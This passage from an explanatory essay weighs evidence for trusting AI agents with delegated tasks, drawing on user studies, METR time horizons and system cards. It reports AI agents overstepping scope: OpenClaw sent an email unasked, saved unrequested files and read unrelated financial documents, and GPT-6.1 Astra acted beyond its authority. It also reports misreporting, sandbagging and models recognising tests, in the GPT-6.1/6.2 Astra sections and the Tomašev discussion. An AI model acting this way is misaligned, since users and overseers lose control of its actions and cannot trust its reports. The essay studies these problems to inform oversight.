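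Respondents wanted to delegate the most in travel, which averaged 2.40, and the least in mental health and emotional support, which averaged 1.51. Trust in AI was also higher for travel (3.32) than for mental health and emotional support (2.49). Respondents disagreed sharply in some areas, such as personal finance, where 17.0% of answers gave the AI the entire task and 18.7% gave it none.

Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task also described in their own words how it should go about it. Of the 2,156 answers that Wheeler and colleagues could classify, 17.2% mentioned reliability, accuracy or safety, and 16.4% asked the AI to adapt to their preferences, history or circumstances. People therefore brought up context nearly as often as competence, though hardly any survey of trust asks about context.

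Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted the AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8% of the classified answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. This is weak support for the conclusion, although some people may have taken the right to approve for granted.

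The respondents were also judging imaginary assistants, so their answers don't reflect how they would feel after an AI booked the wrong flight or saved them the work of booking one. About 62% of them already had a positive view of AI, so the survey may overstate how much other people would delegate.

### Sending the email

Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can search files, send emails and run commands on a user's computer. Most of the students had used chatbots a great deal but had little experience with agents. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table shows the average ratings.

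| Task | Success | Trust | Should ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said in some form that the most confusing or risky part of the task was that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought its content was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

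They distinguish delegation regret from two older problems. A machine can lose people's trust by making a mistake, or it can confuse them while doing the right thing. The second problem, "automation surprise", comes from studies of pilots whose cockpit systems took correct actions they didn't expect. Someone with delegation regret may understand exactly what the agent did and have no complaint about the quality of the work.

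The email is an odd example of acting without authorisation, however, because the task was to write and send it. A human assistant given the same instruction would have permission to send the email. One student admitted asking OpenClaw to send it, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the draft. The students seem to have regretted giving an instruction that left no chance to do so.

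OpenClaw exceeded its scope more clearly in other tasks. When it planned the schedule, it also saved a file on the computer without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 students wrote that this had surprised them. While looking for the payment deadline, it read financial documents unrelated to the question, which worried several students. Although an extra file is much easier to remove than paint, both cases resemble Baier's babysitter, who painted the nursery purple without being asked.

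A student who wanted to approve an email after telling an agent to send it explained, "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." This is a worry about shared context. A student may trust an agent to write good English and to share her goal of getting a helpful reply, and still need to check whether it has mentioned the meeting she missed. She may not realise that she wants to leave the meeting out until she sees it in the draft.

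Doubts about ability could also explain part of the result. The email had the lowest rating for success as well as for trust. We can't tell from the ratings whether some students wanted to check it because it wasn't very good, or marked it down for success because the agent hadn't asked.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that trust fell because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. They point out that submitting the wrong assignment would have been more serious, yet students were happy for the agent to check it without asking. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, and the student would have submitted it. Pochampally and colleagues admit that their design can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effects of whether the agent acts or only advises and whether the result can be undone.

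Every student also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so their ratings of later tasks may reflect growing familiarity or relief that the agent wasn't sending anything else. The emails went to a test account, not to professors. Pochampally and colleagues expect that real emails would produce stronger reactions, which is plausible but untested.

After the session, 14 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw as more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 rated it as riskier, so at least 12 rated it as both. People who judged an agent only by its competence would have no reason to find the more capable one more worrying. These students had a good reason, since an agent can send a rude email itself, while a chatbot that drafts one leaves that decision to the user.

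### Learning how the user works

Asking before every email would have satisfied the students, but it would have taken up much of the time that delegating saves. An agent could instead learn which emails its user would approve. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to learn this for people who organise university seminars. It invites speakers, follows up with those who don't reply and schedules everyone within the available dates.

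DoubleAgents keeps a list of written policies, such as not contacting someone again after three unanswered emails. It shows the organiser the policy behind each plan and lets them edit drafts before they go out. When no policy covers a speaker's reply, the system stops and asks the organiser. For example, if a professor wants to speak by video and the organiser types "Zoom is allowed", the system adds that as a policy and can apply it to the next speaker who asks.

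Ten people used the system on two consecutive days to organise a simulated seminar with four speakers. On a scale from 1 to 7, their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it both draft and send them rose from about 3 to 4.3, just above the midpoint of the scale.

The system writes the same email in both cases, so its writing alone doesn't explain the gap. Someone who reads a draft can fix an overly casual message to a famous professor before it does harm. This fits the students' reaction to OpenClaw, and suggests that people who are used to an agent feel less need to approve its actions, but still feel some.

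Comfort rose most clearly for first invitations, which follow a formula, and did not change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. To write a clarification email, the system has to identify missing information and decide what to ask. One participant said such questions usually fall outside the plan or the policies, so she would want to check them herself.

Much of what Long and colleagues describe here as alignment is shared context. Over the two days, the system acquired a record of how a particular organiser greets friends, how often she chases people and what she will allow, but it didn't come to care more about seminars. One participant said that the system had picked up their style, so they had edited fewer drafts than the first time. An owner could brief an assistant about her tenant in much the same way, by correcting its first reply to a buyer who wants the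 flat empty.

Participants also valued the system for stopping when it was unsure. One said this made them trust it because they knew it wouldn't "just execute something random". Stopping at the right time is a form of competence, but it works only if the system has information about what its user has already decided. In a separate test on 100 invented replies, the system correctly decided whether to ask the user 93% of the time when it was given the policies, and 88% when it was given examples but no policies.

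But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the system learning about its users. Participants might have become more comfortable with any system after two days without problems. The speakers were also simulated, so an awkward email couldn't offend anyone.

Two organisers later used DoubleAgents to invite real speakers to three events, over periods of 4 to 12 days. They found it helpful but still approved everything it did. One of them went back to rehearsing with simulated speakers because "real life is super complex". These trials show that people will let such a system write to real professors under supervision, but not that they would let it do so alone.

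### What people do when they have the choice

People who say they want to be asked before an agent acts might still give it risky work. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what 73 students did while managing posts and user accounts on a website. One group could only click through the pages themselves, a second could also ask an AI assistant to do things for them, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. All three groups did the same 16 tasks, each of which involved creating, reading, updating or deleting something.

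Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but found no sign of this. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when they had to delete something, the same as when they only had to read something, and 0.25 when they had to update something. The differences were not statistically significant.

The differences between people were much larger, and accounted for about half of the variation in how often students wrote to the assistant. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group told to use it as much as possible. Dizon and colleagues suggest that some people may be generally inclined to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust, and the heavy users may equally have disliked clicking through menus.

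Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and it doesn't show that people don't care about risk. The students had nothing of their own to lose, because they were deleting posts from a website built for an experiment, as the experimenters had told them to. The number of messages is also a crude measure of delegation, since a student who carefully describes the right post in one message counts as delegating less than one who needs three attempts.

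It doesn't conflict with the ratings for OpenClaw either, because someone can let an assistant delete a post and still want it to show her the post first. Researchers can use a website where every mistake is harmless to measure how often people delegate, but not to learn what they want the delegate to check.

Larger surveys show a similar wish to stay involved. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults said they were more worried than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say over how it is used in their own lives. They also cite a study by Shao and colleagues that covered 844 work tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

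Even if the experts are right about what AI can do, those workers might have kept control because they doubted the AI's goals, enjoyed the work or feared for their jobs. They might also have disagreed with the experts about its ability. A survey would have to ask about each of these reasons separately to find out which ones mattered.

### Which grounds have the studies tested?

The table groups the studies by the grounds for trust they provide evidence on. It includes scope alongside competence, goals and context because an agent may exceed its permission regardless of its other qualities.

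| Study | Participants | Ground | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | 58 | Competence, and a friendly tone | Conversation only, with nothing delegated |
| McKee and colleagues, first study | 101 | Competence and goals | Partners in a game, whose selfishness players could see |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 | Trust as a whole | Imaginary assistants |
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 | Scope, and perhaps context | Few people, and tasks in a fixed order |
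| Long and colleagues | 10 | Mainly context | Very few people, and no comparison group |
| Dizon and colleagues | 73 | None directly | No measure of trust, and nothing at stake |

The effect of competence on trust in a chatbot is the best supported of these findings. Kadambi and colleagues varied the chatbot's competence, tested every version on each participant, and found a large effect. McKee and colleagues provide good evidence that people will avoid a capable AI whose goals cost them money. Both studies are experiments, so they can show causes, which the survey can't.

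The evidence on shared context is suggestive at best. A study of ten people over two days can't establish that users give an agent more freedom because it has learned their ways, and a study of 20 students can't establish why people want to see an email before it goes out. Both are more useful for showing what to test next. Wheeler and colleagues had enough respondents to test whether suspicion of the provider reduces delegation, and they asked the right question. But because their assistants were imaginary, even that test would not have shown what people do when a real one offers to save them time.

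A better experiment would let people delegate something of their own, such as booking a trip with their own money. The assistant could be accurate or careless, could take payments from hotels or refuse them, and could know the traveller's preferences or start with none, which makes eight versions. The experimenters would tell each traveller which version they had and record what the traveller let it book without asking. This could show how much freedom people give an assistant for each quality. To learn whether experience changes this, the experimenters would need to follow the same travellers over many trips, including some on which the assistant booked the wrong hotel.

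## What evidence should lead you to hand an AI more?

An owner deciding how much of her sale to leave to an assistant has to rely on other people's tests of the underlying AI model, the developer's account of how that model behaves, and what she has seen the assistant do for her, because she can't run a controlled experiment first. She can learn a fair amount about competence from other people's tests, rather less about goals, and almost nothing about shared context, because the testers don't know the details of her situation, such as her tenant.

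### How long a task can it manage?

A success rate means little until you know how hard the tasks were. An assistant that books viewings correctly 95% of the time might still fail at nearly everything that takes a person a whole day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

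METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks in human time, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

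In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would need. The best models also complete nearly all the tasks, so the tests barely distinguish them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported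 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Estimates of shorter time horizons seem more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

Even an exact figure would not transfer directly to selling a flat, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

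The tasks are also unusually tidy, because a program can score them and the instructions contain everything the agent needs. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap between those horizons and the forecasts is growing. Part of that gap could come from staff handing over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even while ability rose. But when Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees, although two of the six top its index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

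METR's most important caveat here is that its tasks are self-contained, so it compares the agent with a new hire or a freelancer and expects someone who already knows the project to be faster. A horizon therefore measures competence on tasks that need little shared context, and the owner's skilled sister would have scored very well on such tasks.

### Why half the time isn't enough

A 50% success rate can be useful to someone who checks the work. Suppose a programmer needs five hours to do a job and half an hour to check whether the AI has done it properly. If she tries the AI first, she spends half an hour checking its work, and in half of cases she then has to do the job herself. This takes her three hours on average, which saves her two.

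Without the check, she has a broken program half the time and doesn't know it. The flat's owner, with £10,000 to gain and £30,000 to lose, would lose £10,000 on average with a delegate that failed half the time.

Reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer, so an agent with a long 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. The table assumes an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, whose odds of success quadruple each time the task length is cut to a quarter. These numbers are invented, but the shape resembles METR's curve.

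| Time a person would need | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |

So this agent would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two days, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

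Even 99% accuracy may be too low for repeated work. If the assistant sends buyers 200 messages and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will make about two mistakes on average and has only about a 13% chance of completing the sale without one.

Failures aren't spread evenly, though. METR looked at an agent running GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user's own experience with one kind of task can therefore be more informative than a published average. If the assistant has booked every viewing correctly since March, the owner has evidence that it can book viewings, but not that it can negotiate.

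She also should not conclude too much from a short clean record. An assistant that fails on 6% of bookings would still get through 50 without a mistake about one time in 22. To be reasonably sure that the failure rate is under 1%, she would need about 300 bookings in a row without a failure, far more than one flat will provide.

### Does it want what you want?

An owner learns little about an assistant's goals by watching it succeed. To judge them, she depends mostly on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users (one test involves a broken search tool), and how it behaves in realistic work settings. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

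A system card is evidence about whether to trust both the assistant and its developer. It reports tests of the model, and a company that publishes embarrassing results also gives users some reason to believe its other claims. Outside evaluators are more independent than the developer, and they can run thousands of trials, including some that would be too risky for an ordinary user to try with her own money.

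The choice of test situations matters more than their number. Suppose the owner thinks her assistant is equally likely to be dependable or opportunistic. A dependable assistant always respects her limits. An opportunistic one always respects them when they don't get in the way of finishing the job, but only 70% of the time when they do. Both kinds behave perfectly in easy cases, where the limits don't get in the way, so a thousand easy cases would leave her still 50% sure that the assistant is dependable.

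Hard cases distinguish a dependable assistant from an opportunistic one. An opportunistic assistant would pass ten hard cases in a row only about 3% of the time, so after ten passes someone could be about 97% sure that their assistant is dependable. A thousand easy cases give little such evidence, just as an estate agent's honesty is largely untested if no one has ever offered them a bribe.

This reasoning assumes that the assistant doesn't know it is taking a test. If an opportunistic assistant recognised half the tests and behaved well in those, ten passes would make the owner only about 84% sure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but it also cites experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed. So the owner should give more weight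 to hard tests that resemble ordinary work, and some weight to how models behave after release.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. The model was designed to do more complex work with less human help, and was due in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority for without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work.

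The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", or reducing its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI therefore had to choose between persistence and restraint, as an owner would. She wants an assistant that keeps chasing a buyer's solicitor for three weeks but stops pressing her tenant to allow viewings once he has refused.

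A delegate may go beyond its scope innocently because it doesn't know where the limits are, in which case the remedy is a better briefing. Inaccurate reports are harder to excuse this way, because the model had a record of its own actions and needed nothing from the user to describe them. They might come from carelessness rather than anything like a wish to mislead, but the effect on the user is much the same, since she can't correct an overstep she never hears about.

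OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes as its most capable model for complex professional projects.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi argues that similar scores should worry people, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models advance. He is predicting a trend, and OpenAI may have better evidence than it has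 published. Still, anyone who uses the model for unsupervised work has good reason to check what it did as well as read its summary.

The case also shows the developer behaving as an owner would hope, at some disadvantage to itself. But the decision rested on OpenAI's own tests and its own idea of an acceptable level. Users learned of it mainly through an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*, and they can't tell from the interview how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to that level.

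### Will it ask?

No system card can cover the owner's feelings about her tenant, but an outside tester can check more generally whether a model notices and asks when an instruction leaves out something important.

A fair test needs pairs of instructions, one complete and one with a detail missing. For example, the owner writes "accept the best offer from a buyer who will keep the tenant" in one version and just "accept the best offer" in the other. A good assistant asks about the tenant only when given the shorter version. If testers used only incomplete instructions, an assistant that asked about everything would get full marks, even though its needless questions would make it frustrating to work with.

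The same point applies to published scores. Long and colleagues' seminar-organising system scored 93% for deciding when to consult its user, but if only ten replies in a hundred called for a question, a system that never asked anything would score 90%.

Tests made up of single questions also don't show how well an assistant serves someone over time. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, report that language models have done well on tests of inferring what other people believe and want, but that the results depend on how testers word the problem. They don't think such results establish that a model can follow one person's wishes over weeks. An assistant may plausibly describe on Monday what its user wants, then fail to revise that description when she changes her mind on Thursday.

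A sensible rule is for the assistant to ask the owner when q × L is greater than c, where q is the chance that its guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of interrupting her. If an interruption costs £5 and the guess has a 2% chance of being wrong, the assistant shouldn't ask her which bin day to give a buyer when a mistake would cost £10, because the expected loss is only 20p. It should ask before choosing a buyer if choosing one she would refuse would cost £20,000, because the expected loss is then £400.

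The hard part is knowing q. The sister would have put it near zero, because "the best offer" didn't seem ambiguous to her. OpenAI's advice to developers who build on GPT-6.2 Astra partly addresses this. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep working, and state what it assumed. They also tell it to stop when the scope changes substantially, when it can't go on, or when the user has to decide something, and to check before doing anything irreversible. An assistant that wrote "I'm assuming that any buyer with the money is acceptable" would have alerted the owner even though it saw no reason to ask. But if the assistant thought the assumption was too obvious to mention, the owner would be no better off.

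### What memory and files add

The owner could instead give the assistant a memory of past conversations or access to her email, so that it can find the answer itself. If she once complained to a friend about landlords who evict people, the assistant may infer more about the sale than she would think to include in a briefing. This reduces the context error in the loss formula for choosing a delegate and leaves the other terms unchanged.

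Old messages can also mislead. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an assistant has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints. The owner may have written last year that she needed the tenant gone by August only because her brother was planning to move in at the time.

Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks which need a lot of context expose more private information, while those that need little can go to a delegate the principal trusts less. The owner can therefore split the work. An assistant that drafts the advert needs the floor plan and the service charge, but not her whole inbox, which also contains her salary, her medical appointments and the date by which she has to sell.

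The deadline is especially risky to share with an assistant that talks to buyers. If a buyer asks whether the seller is in a hurry, the assistant can hint at the answer without saying anything false, for example by offering a viewing the same evening. An assistant that has never seen the deadline can't reveal it. For most of the sale, a page of written preferences would give the owner much of the benefit of sharing ten years of email while exposing far less. The page will leave out whatever she has forgotten she cares about, but she can add to it whenever the assistant gets something wrong.

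### How the task changes the evidence you need

An assistant that is good enough for one task may be far from good enough for another that takes just as much skill. Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that explain why, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how much success depends on preference.

Some of these features can stand in for trust. Suppose f is the chance that the assistant makes a mistake, d is the chance that the owner detects it in time to put it right, and L is the damage if she doesn't. Then:

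expected loss = f × (1 − d) × L

If an assistant makes mistakes 10% of the time and its user catches 90% of them, as many mistakes get through as with an unchecked assistant that makes mistakes 1% of the time. The user can therefore hand over easily checked work on quite weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formally verified code as tasks where checking can almost replace trust, and open-ended research as one where it can't.

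For d to be high, the owner must be able to see the mistake and still reverse it. An email that she can read but can't recall fails the second condition. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an email to an outsider as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, and the students who used OpenClaw felt the same way. If an email wrongly tells a buyer that the flat will be empty in June, a correction may come too late, because the buyer may already have given notice on a rented home.

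Matters of taste pose a different problem. Only the owner can say whether an advert sounds like her, so neither METR nor an outside evaluator can test for it in advance. Tomašev and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of feedback for such tasks. That works for an advert, which is easy to redraft, but not for choosing a buyer, because the owner can't accept three in turn to see which one feels right.

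Asking for the owner's approval doesn't automatically raise d. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that several coding agents ask people to allow or refuse commands without enough time to assess them. Someone who understands nothing about a command can still press "allow", and d is then close to zero however many times the agent asks. Mirsky and colleagues add that repeated requests are a burden, and that passing a decision to a person is useless if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to make it.

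Explanations don't reliably help either. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. People did better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. He therefore proposes that a delegate should record, with every important choice, what would have made it choose differently. If the delegate writes "I recommend Ms Khan because she has her mortgage agreed", the owner can verify the mortgage and has some idea what to do if it falls through. Lumbroso illustrates the proposal with episodes from his own work, which he doesn't present as proof. The proposal's main attraction is that it makes reasons testable, so a check can expose an invented one.

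Checking takes time too, and for critical work it may use up everything the owner saved by delegating. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a human delegate may then be cheaper. An owner who has to verify each of an assistant's 200 messages may gain nothing by using it instead of an estate agent.

### Selling the flat with an assistant

The table applies these features to three parts of the sale.

| | Drafting the advert | Answering buyers | Accepting an offer |
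|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner check it? | Yes, in five minutes | Any one message, but hardly all of them | The price, yes; the buyer's plans, barely |
| Can she undo it? | Completely, until it goes online | Partly | With difficulty, and later not at all |
| Who else sees it? | Nobody yet | Buyers | The buyer, the solicitors and soon the tenant |
| How much is taste? | Much of the wording | The tone | Which buyer she can live with |

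When an AI drafts the advert for a flat, shared context is the weakest ground for trusting it. A current model writes good adverts, but it hasn't been told that the boiler is new or that the second bedroom gets no sun, and it may fill the gaps with whatever flats usually have. The owner knows the flat, so she will spot most errors as she reads. The AI's goals hardly matter at this stage, because it can't do anything with the draft. She needs almost no evidence about the AI before she lets it try, provided that she publishes the advert herself.

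Competence should rarely be the problem when an assistant answers buyers, because each message is short and easy. A page of facts, with an instruction to stop at anything the page doesn't cover, will deal with much of the missing context. The assistant's goals are the weakest ground for trust. Most buyers want to know about parking, and answering them correctly is an easy test of those goals. A buyer who offers £15,000 more if the flat is empty by June is a harder test, because an assistant that puts closing the sale first might promise this and then leave the promise out of its weekly summary.

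The owner should ask a friend to pose as such a buyer during the first week, while she is still approving every message, rather than wait for a real one. If the assistant refers the question to her, she learns more than she would from a hundred replies about parking. One test proves little, so she should have the friend try several versions, including one where the buyer is charming and in a hurry.

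When she stops approving messages, she should keep the full record and not rely on the assistant's account of it. If she reads 20 of 200 messages at random, she will probably find a common fault. When ten of the 200 contain it, she has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one. She has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a single disastrous promise this way, so she would do better to search the record for every message that mentions the tenant, the price or a date.

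She can widen the assistant's scope gradually. After a few weeks it could book viewings without asking, since a wrong booking means a wasted trip for someone. It should still consult her on anything a buyer might reasonably treat as a promise.

All three grounds for trust are weaker when it comes to accepting an offer. The benchmarks don't cover judging a buyer's intentions, the developer's tests can't show how the assistant would weigh £10,000 against her tenant's home, and she has never told anyone how she would make that trade-off. Shared context is the weakest, because even a perfectly loyal assistant would have to guess at a preference that she may discover only when she sees the offers.

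The owner also has very little to gain by letting the assistant choose the buyer. She may receive three offers, and comparing them might take her an hour. If her hour is worth £50, and the assistant has even a 1% chance of choosing a buyer she would have paid £20,000 to avoid, the expected loss is £200. The assistant would have to avoid such buyers more than 99.75% of the time for her to come out ahead, and no evidence available to her could establish that. So she should make the choice herself and let the assistant chase proof of funds, set out the offers side by side, and say what would change its recommendation.

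In England and Wales she has a further protection, because an accepted offer doesn't usually bind either side until they exchange contracts. If the assistant accepted the wrong buyer, she could still withdraw, though this would cause some bad feeling and a few weeks' delay. She should certainly not let the assistant instruct the solicitor to exchange.

An owner who will be out of reach for a month may have to let someone else decide. A minimum price and a written promise to keep the tenant would rule out the worst offers, but not one from a buyer who agrees to both and plans two years of building work. She could also require the neighbour's approval. He is no better at selling flats than the assistant, but he knows why she would mind the building work.
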